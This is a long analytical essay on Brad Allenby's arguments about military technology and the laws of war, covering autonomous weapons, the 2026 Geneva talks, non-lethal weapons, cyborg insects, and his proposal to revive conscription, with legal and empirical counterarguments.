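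Software of this kind can also bring its engineers closer to the fighting. On 31 March 2026 Iran's Revolutionary Guards named eighteen American technology companies, including Palantir, Microsoft and Google, as "legitimate targets" and told their employees to evacuate. International law doesn't allow a state to treat a whole workforce as targets. Keskin Kalyon concludes that most of Palantir's employees, including engineers who build its general infrastructure, keep their protection from attack. Those who operate Maven to supply intelligence for the campaign against Iran may lose that protection while they do so, even if they don't know which strikes will follow.

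Michael Schmitt has proposed a broader test, based on how critical a person's work is to the violence, under which Iran's nuclear scientists might have been lawful targets in 2025. The ICRC's guidance rightly rejects this test, because armies tend to think the other side's best engineers are critical. But the ICRC's narrower test depends on facts about a company's internal organisation that an enemy is unlikely to know.

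### Killing civilians, but not stunning them

Allenby also raises a puzzle about non-lethal weapons, which the legal replies so far don't address. If gunmen fire from inside a crowd, soldiers may shoot back, within the limits of proportionality, even if some bystanders will probably die. But on Allenby's reading, they may not use a non-lethal weapon on the whole crowd, although everyone might survive. His example is the Active Denial System, which heats the skin with a beam of millimetre waves until people move away.

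Allenby overstates the ban. Soldiers keeping order, for instance at a food queue, are doing police work, and police may use non-lethal force against civilians. The puzzle remains when a crowd of civilians is in the middle of a battle, because aiming a painful weapon at them then looks like an attack.

The strict rule is still partly justified, because weapons meant to be non-lethal can kill. When Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic gas into a Moscow theatre in 2002 to end a siege, about 130 hostages died, nearly all of them from the gas. An army could also stun a crowd to make it easier to shoot the fighters in it. These are reasons to test such weapons rigorously and limit their use, but they don't show that bullets are safer. If a weapon really did spare nearly everyone, the strict rule would put civilians at greater risk by prohibiting its use.

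### Cyborg insects

In 2006 the Pentagon's research agency DARPA asked scientists to build drones out of live insects and electronics, as Pimentel (2017), in *Cyber Insect Drones*, recounts. Allenby considered such devices close to practical use, according to ASU News' *Defense technologies raise critical questions*. They now exist; Salon (2025) discusses whether people have a right to control animals that may feel pain. In the 2014 slides, Allenby uses them to show how a technology can look good to an army and bad to the society that pays for it. He works through three levels:

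1. *Military effectiveness.* A beetle carrying a sensor could show whether there are children in a house before an air strike. It serves the army's goal of killing fewer civilians, so the army adopts it.
2. *Use in civil society.* Police borrow the beetle to look for terrorists, then for ordinary criminals, and private firms add it to their own surveillance. Allenby would go ahead at this level too, but warns that the technology alone may not make anyone safer.
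3. *Long-term social effects.* Privacy shrinks and power moves to whoever owns the technology. Allenby thinks this could enable a "soft" or "hard" totalitarian state, run by government, companies or both.

The benefit at the first level may thus fundamentally conflict with the harm at the third. Armies usually base their decisions on the first level because its effects are visible at the time, while effects at the other levels emerge only as people use the technology.

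This is useful as a checklist, but it can't settle whether to build the beetle because it gives no odds for any outcome. Allenby admits that people understand little about how likely such scenarios are. The widespread surveillance at the third level also doesn't really depend on insects. Phones and doorbell cameras have spread it without a military beetle, and banning the beetle would have done little to stop them.

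Still, it identifies a gap in the laws of war. States that have joined the 1977 treaty on wars between states must check whether a new weapon would break international law, but the check doesn't cover what the police might do with it ten years later. Protection against that has to come from privacy law and domestic politics.

### Who has the powerful tools?

The publisher's claim that terrorist groups and corporations now have governments' tools is largely right for cyberattacks. In a 2026 paper, the ICRC quotes a warning from states that some non-state actors "have demonstrated ICT capabilities previously only available to States", and adds that civilian hackers are already using AI. Some AI tools can now perform complex tasks at every stage of a cyberattack, from finding a weakness to exploiting it. The ICRC worries that widely available tools with poor safeguards will spread these abilities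 to people who don't know or don't care about the laws of war.

The claim is weaker for other kinds of force. A terrorist group may be able to obtain the software, but it can't assemble the satellites and aircraft used to carry out air strikes from a list of 1,000 targets. Corporations have gained more than terrorists have, because armies now depend on corporate models and data centres.

The ICRC has also moved slightly closer to Allenby's view since Neil Davison's 2012 reply. In its 2026 paper, it still holds that existing law applies to new tools, but it asks states to consider whether that law provides enough protection against increasingly autonomous cyber tools, "or whether additional limits are needed".

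## Allenby's proposals on law, autonomous weapons and conscription

Allenby spends more time on diagnosis than on remedies, but he wants states to jointly rethink the laws of war, thinks a well-known proposal to ban autonomous weapons would backfire, and would bring back the draft. Only his support for the draft is certainly in the book. The other two positions come from a 2014 article and a 2016 talk.

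### Rethinking the laws of war

Allenby and Mattick ended their 2012 essay, as reprinted in Gulf News, by calling for a "sophisticated and adaptive institutional capability" that would notice critical changes as they happen, work out the implications and respond responsibly. They thought new treaties on drones, cyberconflict or lethal robots might be useful "as learning experience" but would only patch an obsolete regime. Arizona State University's announcement of the essay, *Rewriting the rules of war* (2012), put it more bluntly, saying that war now "requires a new rule book".

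By 2014 Allenby was more careful. In *Are new technologies undermining the laws of war?* he asks for a "deliberate and focused international dialogue" that includes a range of cultures and institutions. He points out that the existing laws developed over a long time with contributions from many cultures, which is a reason not to throw them away. The dialogue's value would depend on which rules are open to discussion and which rules soldiers follow in the meantime.

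It's risky to tell governments that a rule is obsolete before anyone has written its replacement. *Technological change and the evolution of the law of war*, by the legal scholar Rain Liivoja, cites both the 2012 essay and a January 2002 memorandum by Alberto Gonzales, then the White House counsel. Gonzales advised President Bush that the war on terrorism "renders obsolete" the Geneva limits on questioning enemy prisoners. Allenby plainly wants better rules, but a government that wants fewer rules can use the same argument.

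Some lawyers think existing law can cope, at least with robots. Anderson, Reisner and Waxman (2014), in *Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, expect autonomy to increase in small steps. At first, a robot might detect an enemy weapon and alert a person, who decides whether to fire. A later model might fire unless the person vetoes the shot, and a still later one might need permission only when the predicted civilian harm exceeds a set level. The lawyers propose regulating such systems within current law at each stage, from development to use.

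Lawyers reviewing a new weapon already ask whether it is indiscriminate by nature, whether it causes needless suffering to combatants, and whether its harmful effects would escape control, as a virus would. Anderson and colleagues argue that autonomy by itself doesn't make a weapon fail any of these tests. The commander must also use the weapon lawfully. An automatic gun that shoots down missiles on the open sea is lawful, but a captain who left it firing at everything that moved in a harbour full of fishing boats would break the law.

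This works fairly well for machines, although it leaves each government to review its own weapons. It does less to address Allenby's wider worry about when hostility becomes war. Its main advantage is that the old rules stay in force while lawyers work on them.

### The proposed ban on autonomous weapons

In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, sponsored an open letter in which AI and robotics researchers warned against an arms race in military AI and asked for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". More than 20,000 people signed it.

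In a talk in May 2016, Allenby objected that "AI" had no agreed definition. Some people counted land mines as AI, because a mine senses its surroundings and acts on what it senses. He found "military" just as unclear. The signers seemed to have conventional weapons in mind, but he read Gerasimov and *Unrestricted Warfare* as showing that Russia and China used AI mainly for information and internet operations, which the letter didn't cover.

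He also thought the signers assumed that Western values were universal. In Document 9, a 2013 internal directive, China's Communist Party had rejected "universal values" as a threat to its leadership, and Russia had rejected them too. Allenby therefore expected that neither country would give up a technology it wanted, and that a ban would unintentionally favour both over the United States.

The talk's other case was fracking. Allenby complained that people in Europe and the United States debated its environmental and economic effects and mostly ignored what it did to the balance of power between Russia and the West. He wanted the AI debate to go deeper in the same way, and said he didn't want to stifle it. Nor was he against international rules in principle, since he was one of the eleven authors of Marchant, Allenby and colleagues, in *International Governance of Autonomous Military Robots*.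 (Another was George Lucas, who later endorsed the book.)

The point about land mines is weaker than it looks, because the letter was obviously about weapons that choose among targets, which Anderson and colleagues separate from weapons that a target merely triggers. They object more convincingly that a drone that waits for human approval may be almost the same machine as one that doesn't. An outside observer could hardly tell them apart, and the owner could reprogram one into the other. A human supervisor's veto may not mean much either if the supervisor has only two seconds to use it.

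They agree with Allenby that a ban could give a clear advantage to states that refuse to join or that cheat. Recent experience with land mines supports this view. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states announced that they would leave the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines because they felt threatened by Russia, which had never joined the treaty.

The campaigners also have arguments that don't depend on the arms race. In a 2018 report, Human Rights Watch appealed to the Martens Clause, a provision in many treaties on war. Under the clause, people not covered by a specific rule are still protected by established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". The organisation argues that a machine can't feel compassion, weigh an unforeseen situation or appreciate the value of the life it takes. It adds that nobody could fairly be held responsible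 when an autonomous weapon did something unforeseen, and that an enemy might hack or deceive such a weapon.

Anderson and colleagues reply that soldiers also feel fear, anger and a desire for revenge, and that much of the law of war exists to restrain those feelings. A machine that doesn't fear for its life can wait before shooting. This is a good answer to the point about compassion but not to the one about dignity, because Human Rights Watch objects to an algorithm deciding who dies even if it kills fewer people. How much that objection should count against lives saved is a moral disagreement that better sensors won't resolve.

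Human Rights Watch also argues that regulation would not be enough. A rule that confined the weapons to, say, the open sea would still let armies build them, and they could spread to governments and groups that ignored the rule. Anderson and colleagues reply that the underlying technology will spread anyway, because private companies are developing it for cars and surgery.

### What happened in Geneva

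States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. The convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted negotiations on binding rules to begin by the end of 2026, and the convention's review conference in November was the obvious chance to start them.

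Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries proposed opening negotiations. By the middle of the week, the Stop Killer Robots campaign counted 98 states in favour of a binding agreement (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Magnus Løvold, who works for the advocacy group Lex International, writes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) that the majority kept weakening its text to win over Russia and the United States. At about two in the morning on the last day, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three both had been removed.

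The states agreed instead to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028, without deciding whether it would be binding. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", while activists called it a watered-down mandate. The activists say drones that can strike targets independently have already appeared in a few conflicts but are not yet widely used.

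Allenby was right that a ban would conflict with the interests of powerful states. But if a ban would favour Russia, it's odd that Russia opposed one so strongly. A government that expected to cheat, or that didn't need the weapons, could have signed and let the treaty constrain the Americans. The simpler explanation is that Russia wants autonomous weapons and a treaty would restrict them. American resistance does fit Allenby's view, since the United States also expects to lose something from strict rules.

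The demand for a treaty does not look especially Western either. Brazil, Mexico and Panama were among the countries that proposed negotiations, and the Martens Clause is named after the Russian diplomat who suggested it in 1899.

The result is also discouraging for Allenby's other proposal. The Geneva talks were a deliberate international dialogue among many cultures about a single class of weapon, and after more than a decade the participants couldn't agree on the word "negotiate". A dialogue about all the laws of war would give every government more to object to. Løvold concludes that states serious about a treaty must now seek it outside the convention. Supporters of the mine ban did that in the 1990s and quickly got a treaty, but Russia, China and the United States didn't join it.

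### A draft to make war harder

George Lucas's endorsement on CSPO's page mentions "the reinstatement of universal conscription" as one of the book's recommendations. Allenby had already argued for this with Mark Hagerott, then at the US Naval Academy, in *Universal Conscription as Technology Policy*, published in Issues in Science and Technology in winter 2014. They wanted conscription to give the whole country a stake in decisions about war and to bring scarce technical skills into the forces, rather than to raise a mass army to fight another mass army.

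Allenby and Hagerott's argument about war starts with drones. A pilot stationed outside Las Vegas can fly a drone over Afghanistan without any risk of being killed. This protects the pilot but also removes one reason for politicians to hesitate before going to war. The United States had ended the draft in 1973, so most families already knew that none of their members would be sent to war. Allenby and Hagerott feared that these two changes together would make war politically easy, without anyone having chosen that result.

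They saw no prospect of slowing the technology, so they looked for another barrier to war. If everyone of a certain age might have to serve, young people and their parents would pay more attention before a war began. They write that if technology makes war too easy, the draft is "one of the few ways to keep it ...".

Some evidence suggests that low risk to a country's own forces loosens political control over war. In 2011 the Obama administration told Congress that American air operations over Libya did not amount to "hostilities" under the law that limits a president's power to wage war, partly because American forces faced little danger of casualties. Human Rights Watch also lists a lower threshold for war among the dangers of autonomous weapons.

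Anderson and colleagues answer that this concern applies equally to artillery, missiles and crewed aircraft that attack from a distance, and that nobody considers those illegal. The features that critics say make war too easy also protect soldiers and sometimes civilians. Leaders also start wars that are difficult, as Russia did in Ukraine.

Allenby and Hagerott also worried about a growing distance between the armed forces and everyone else. By their figures, 86 members of the House and 17 senators had served in the military, or 19% of Congress, compared with a peak of 77% in 1977–78. Alabama, with fewer than 5 million people, had ten university host programmes for Army officer training, while the Los Angeles area, with more than 12 million, had four. In a separate Slate article, described in Arizona State University's *Allenby: Bring back the draft*, Allenby wrote that civilians without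 military experience swing between neglecting the armed forces and adulating them.

It's less clear that a Congress full of veterans would keep the country out of wars. In August 1964, when many members were veterans of the Second World War, the House voted 416 to 0 for the resolution that opened the way to large-scale war in Vietnam. In *Speak Softly and Carry a Big Stick?* (2002), Christopher Gelpi and Peter Feaver examined nearly two centuries of American history and found that the United States started fewer military disputes when more of its leaders were veterans, but used more force in the disputes it did start. This partly supports Allenby and Hagerott, though a draft would take decades to change who sits in Congress.

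### Would it work, and would it be right?

David Henderson, an economist, argued on the website Econlib in September 2015 that such a draft would be wrong even if it did prevent wars. Most people think it immoral to use innocent people as human shields, even when this stops the other side from firing, because it puts the lives of those used as shields at risk without their consent. Henderson says drafting young people to alarm their parents does the same thing.

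One of Henderson's readers objected to his comparison of conscripts with hostages, replying that a conscript's chance of dying is far lower. The lower risk makes the wrong smaller, but the conscript still has no choice. A better reply is that many people accept conscription when a country is in danger, so compulsion can't always be wrong. But a draft for national defence needs conscripts to do a job. In Allenby and Hagerott's first argument, conscripts serve their purpose partly by being at risk, which makes Henderson's comparison uncomfortable.

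Henderson also doubts that the plan would work. An influential parent who wants to protect a child has a tiny chance of stopping a war by campaigning against it, but a much better chance of getting the child an exemption or a safe posting. Another reader reasonably asked for evidence that rich families in Israel or Switzerland manage to do this. The American experience in Vietnam gives Henderson better support, because student deferments kept many better-off young men out of the war for years.

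Researchers have tested both steps of the argument. In *Drafting Support for War* (2011), Michael Horowitz and Matthew Levendusky found in survey experiments that people supported a proposed war less when they read that it would involve a draft. Self-interest explained much of the drop. In *Dangerous Drafts?* (2011), Jeffrey Pickering found that countries with conscript armies were more likely to use military force between 1946 and 2001 than those with volunteer armies.

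Both findings can be right, because a draft may make voters more reluctant to support war while giving leaders a large supply of soldiers, and the supply may matter more. Countries with dangerous neighbours are more likely to have both a draft and wars, and statistical controls may not fully account for this. Still, Allenby and Hagerott's argument depends on a draft reducing the number of wars, and Pickering's results suggest the opposite.

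Their plan has a difficulty that neither study addresses. If machines keep soldiers out of danger, conscripts will be safe too, and their parents will have little reason to object. Allenby and Hagerott reply that drone pilots can suffer post-traumatic stress and that terrorists may attack soldiers wherever they are stationed. Those risks are real, but much smaller than the risk of being sent to an infantry battalion in Vietnam. The size of the forces also weakens the effect. About 4 million Americans turn 18 each year, and the active forces have about 1.3 million members, so most people in a universal draft would never serve unless the forces grew enormously.

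### Drafting the experts

Allenby and Hagerott also argue that volunteers will not supply the skills the forces need. They describe good hackers as people who live on Coke and Skittles and have no wish to join a strict hierarchy. The forces also need people who can manage hackers, and financial experts who can help protect banks. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who built the US Navy's nuclear fleet, dealt with a similar shortage by creating special routes for qualified civilians. In Issues in Science and Technology, Allenby and Hagerott argue that this approach would no longer be enough, because the need now extends across nearly every field of technology and one determined admiral could not meet it.

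Allenby and Hagerott expected conscription to benefit civilians too, because conscripts would go home after a year or two with a more realistic idea of what advanced weapons can do. Conscripts would also bring some independence into the ranks. Allenby had led draftees during the Vietnam period and found them opinionated and hard to manage, which he and Hagerott considered partly an advantage over a force in which everyone thinks alike.

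Drafting 18-year-olds is a poor way to find cybersecurity experts. Few of them know how to protect a bank's network, and those who learn will leave soon afterwards. The military could pay specialists more, shorten their basic training or hire civilians. Conscription would make sense only if those measures failed.

Allenby told The State Press that in the book he says "we should consider drafting old people instead of young people", which would deal with part of this problem. As technology takes over physical tasks, an army has less need for fit recruits, and older people are more likely to have the expertise it lacks. A student the newspaper interviewed pointed out that private employers would object loudly to losing workers in their most productive years.

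Drafting older people would also weaken Henderson's moral objection, because it would put the voters themselves at risk instead of threatening their children to influence them. But a 50-year-old database engineer would probably serve at a desk, away from danger. One draft still can't easily both supply skills and discourage war, because the first requires putting draftees where they are useful and the second requires putting them, or at least being ready to put them, where they might be killed.

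Conscription has become more popular with governments since 2014, mostly for the old reason that they want more soldiers. Sweden, which Allenby and Hagerott listed among the countries that had given it up, brought it back in 2017, and Latvia did the same in 2023, both because they were worried about Russia.

The United States has made only smaller changes. Issues in Science and Technology's *A Universal Draft?* (2021) revived the article when Senate Democrats were considering whether women should have to register for a possible draft, but Congress did not adopt the idea. In December 2025 Congress made registration automatic for men of draft age, to take effect within a year. Registration only puts names on a list, and Congress would have to pass another law before the government could draft anyone.

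To recruit people with technical skills, the Army has gone back to something like Rickover's method. In June 2025 it commissioned four current or former executives of Palantir, Meta and OpenAI as part-time lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve. Some of the people Allenby thought would never join did volunteer, once the Army offered them high rank and spared them ordinary basic training. But recruiting four senior advisers doesn't show that the Army can recruit hundreds of people to guard its networks at night. The advisers' companies also sell technology to the armed forces, a conflict of interest that a draft by lottery would mostly avoid.
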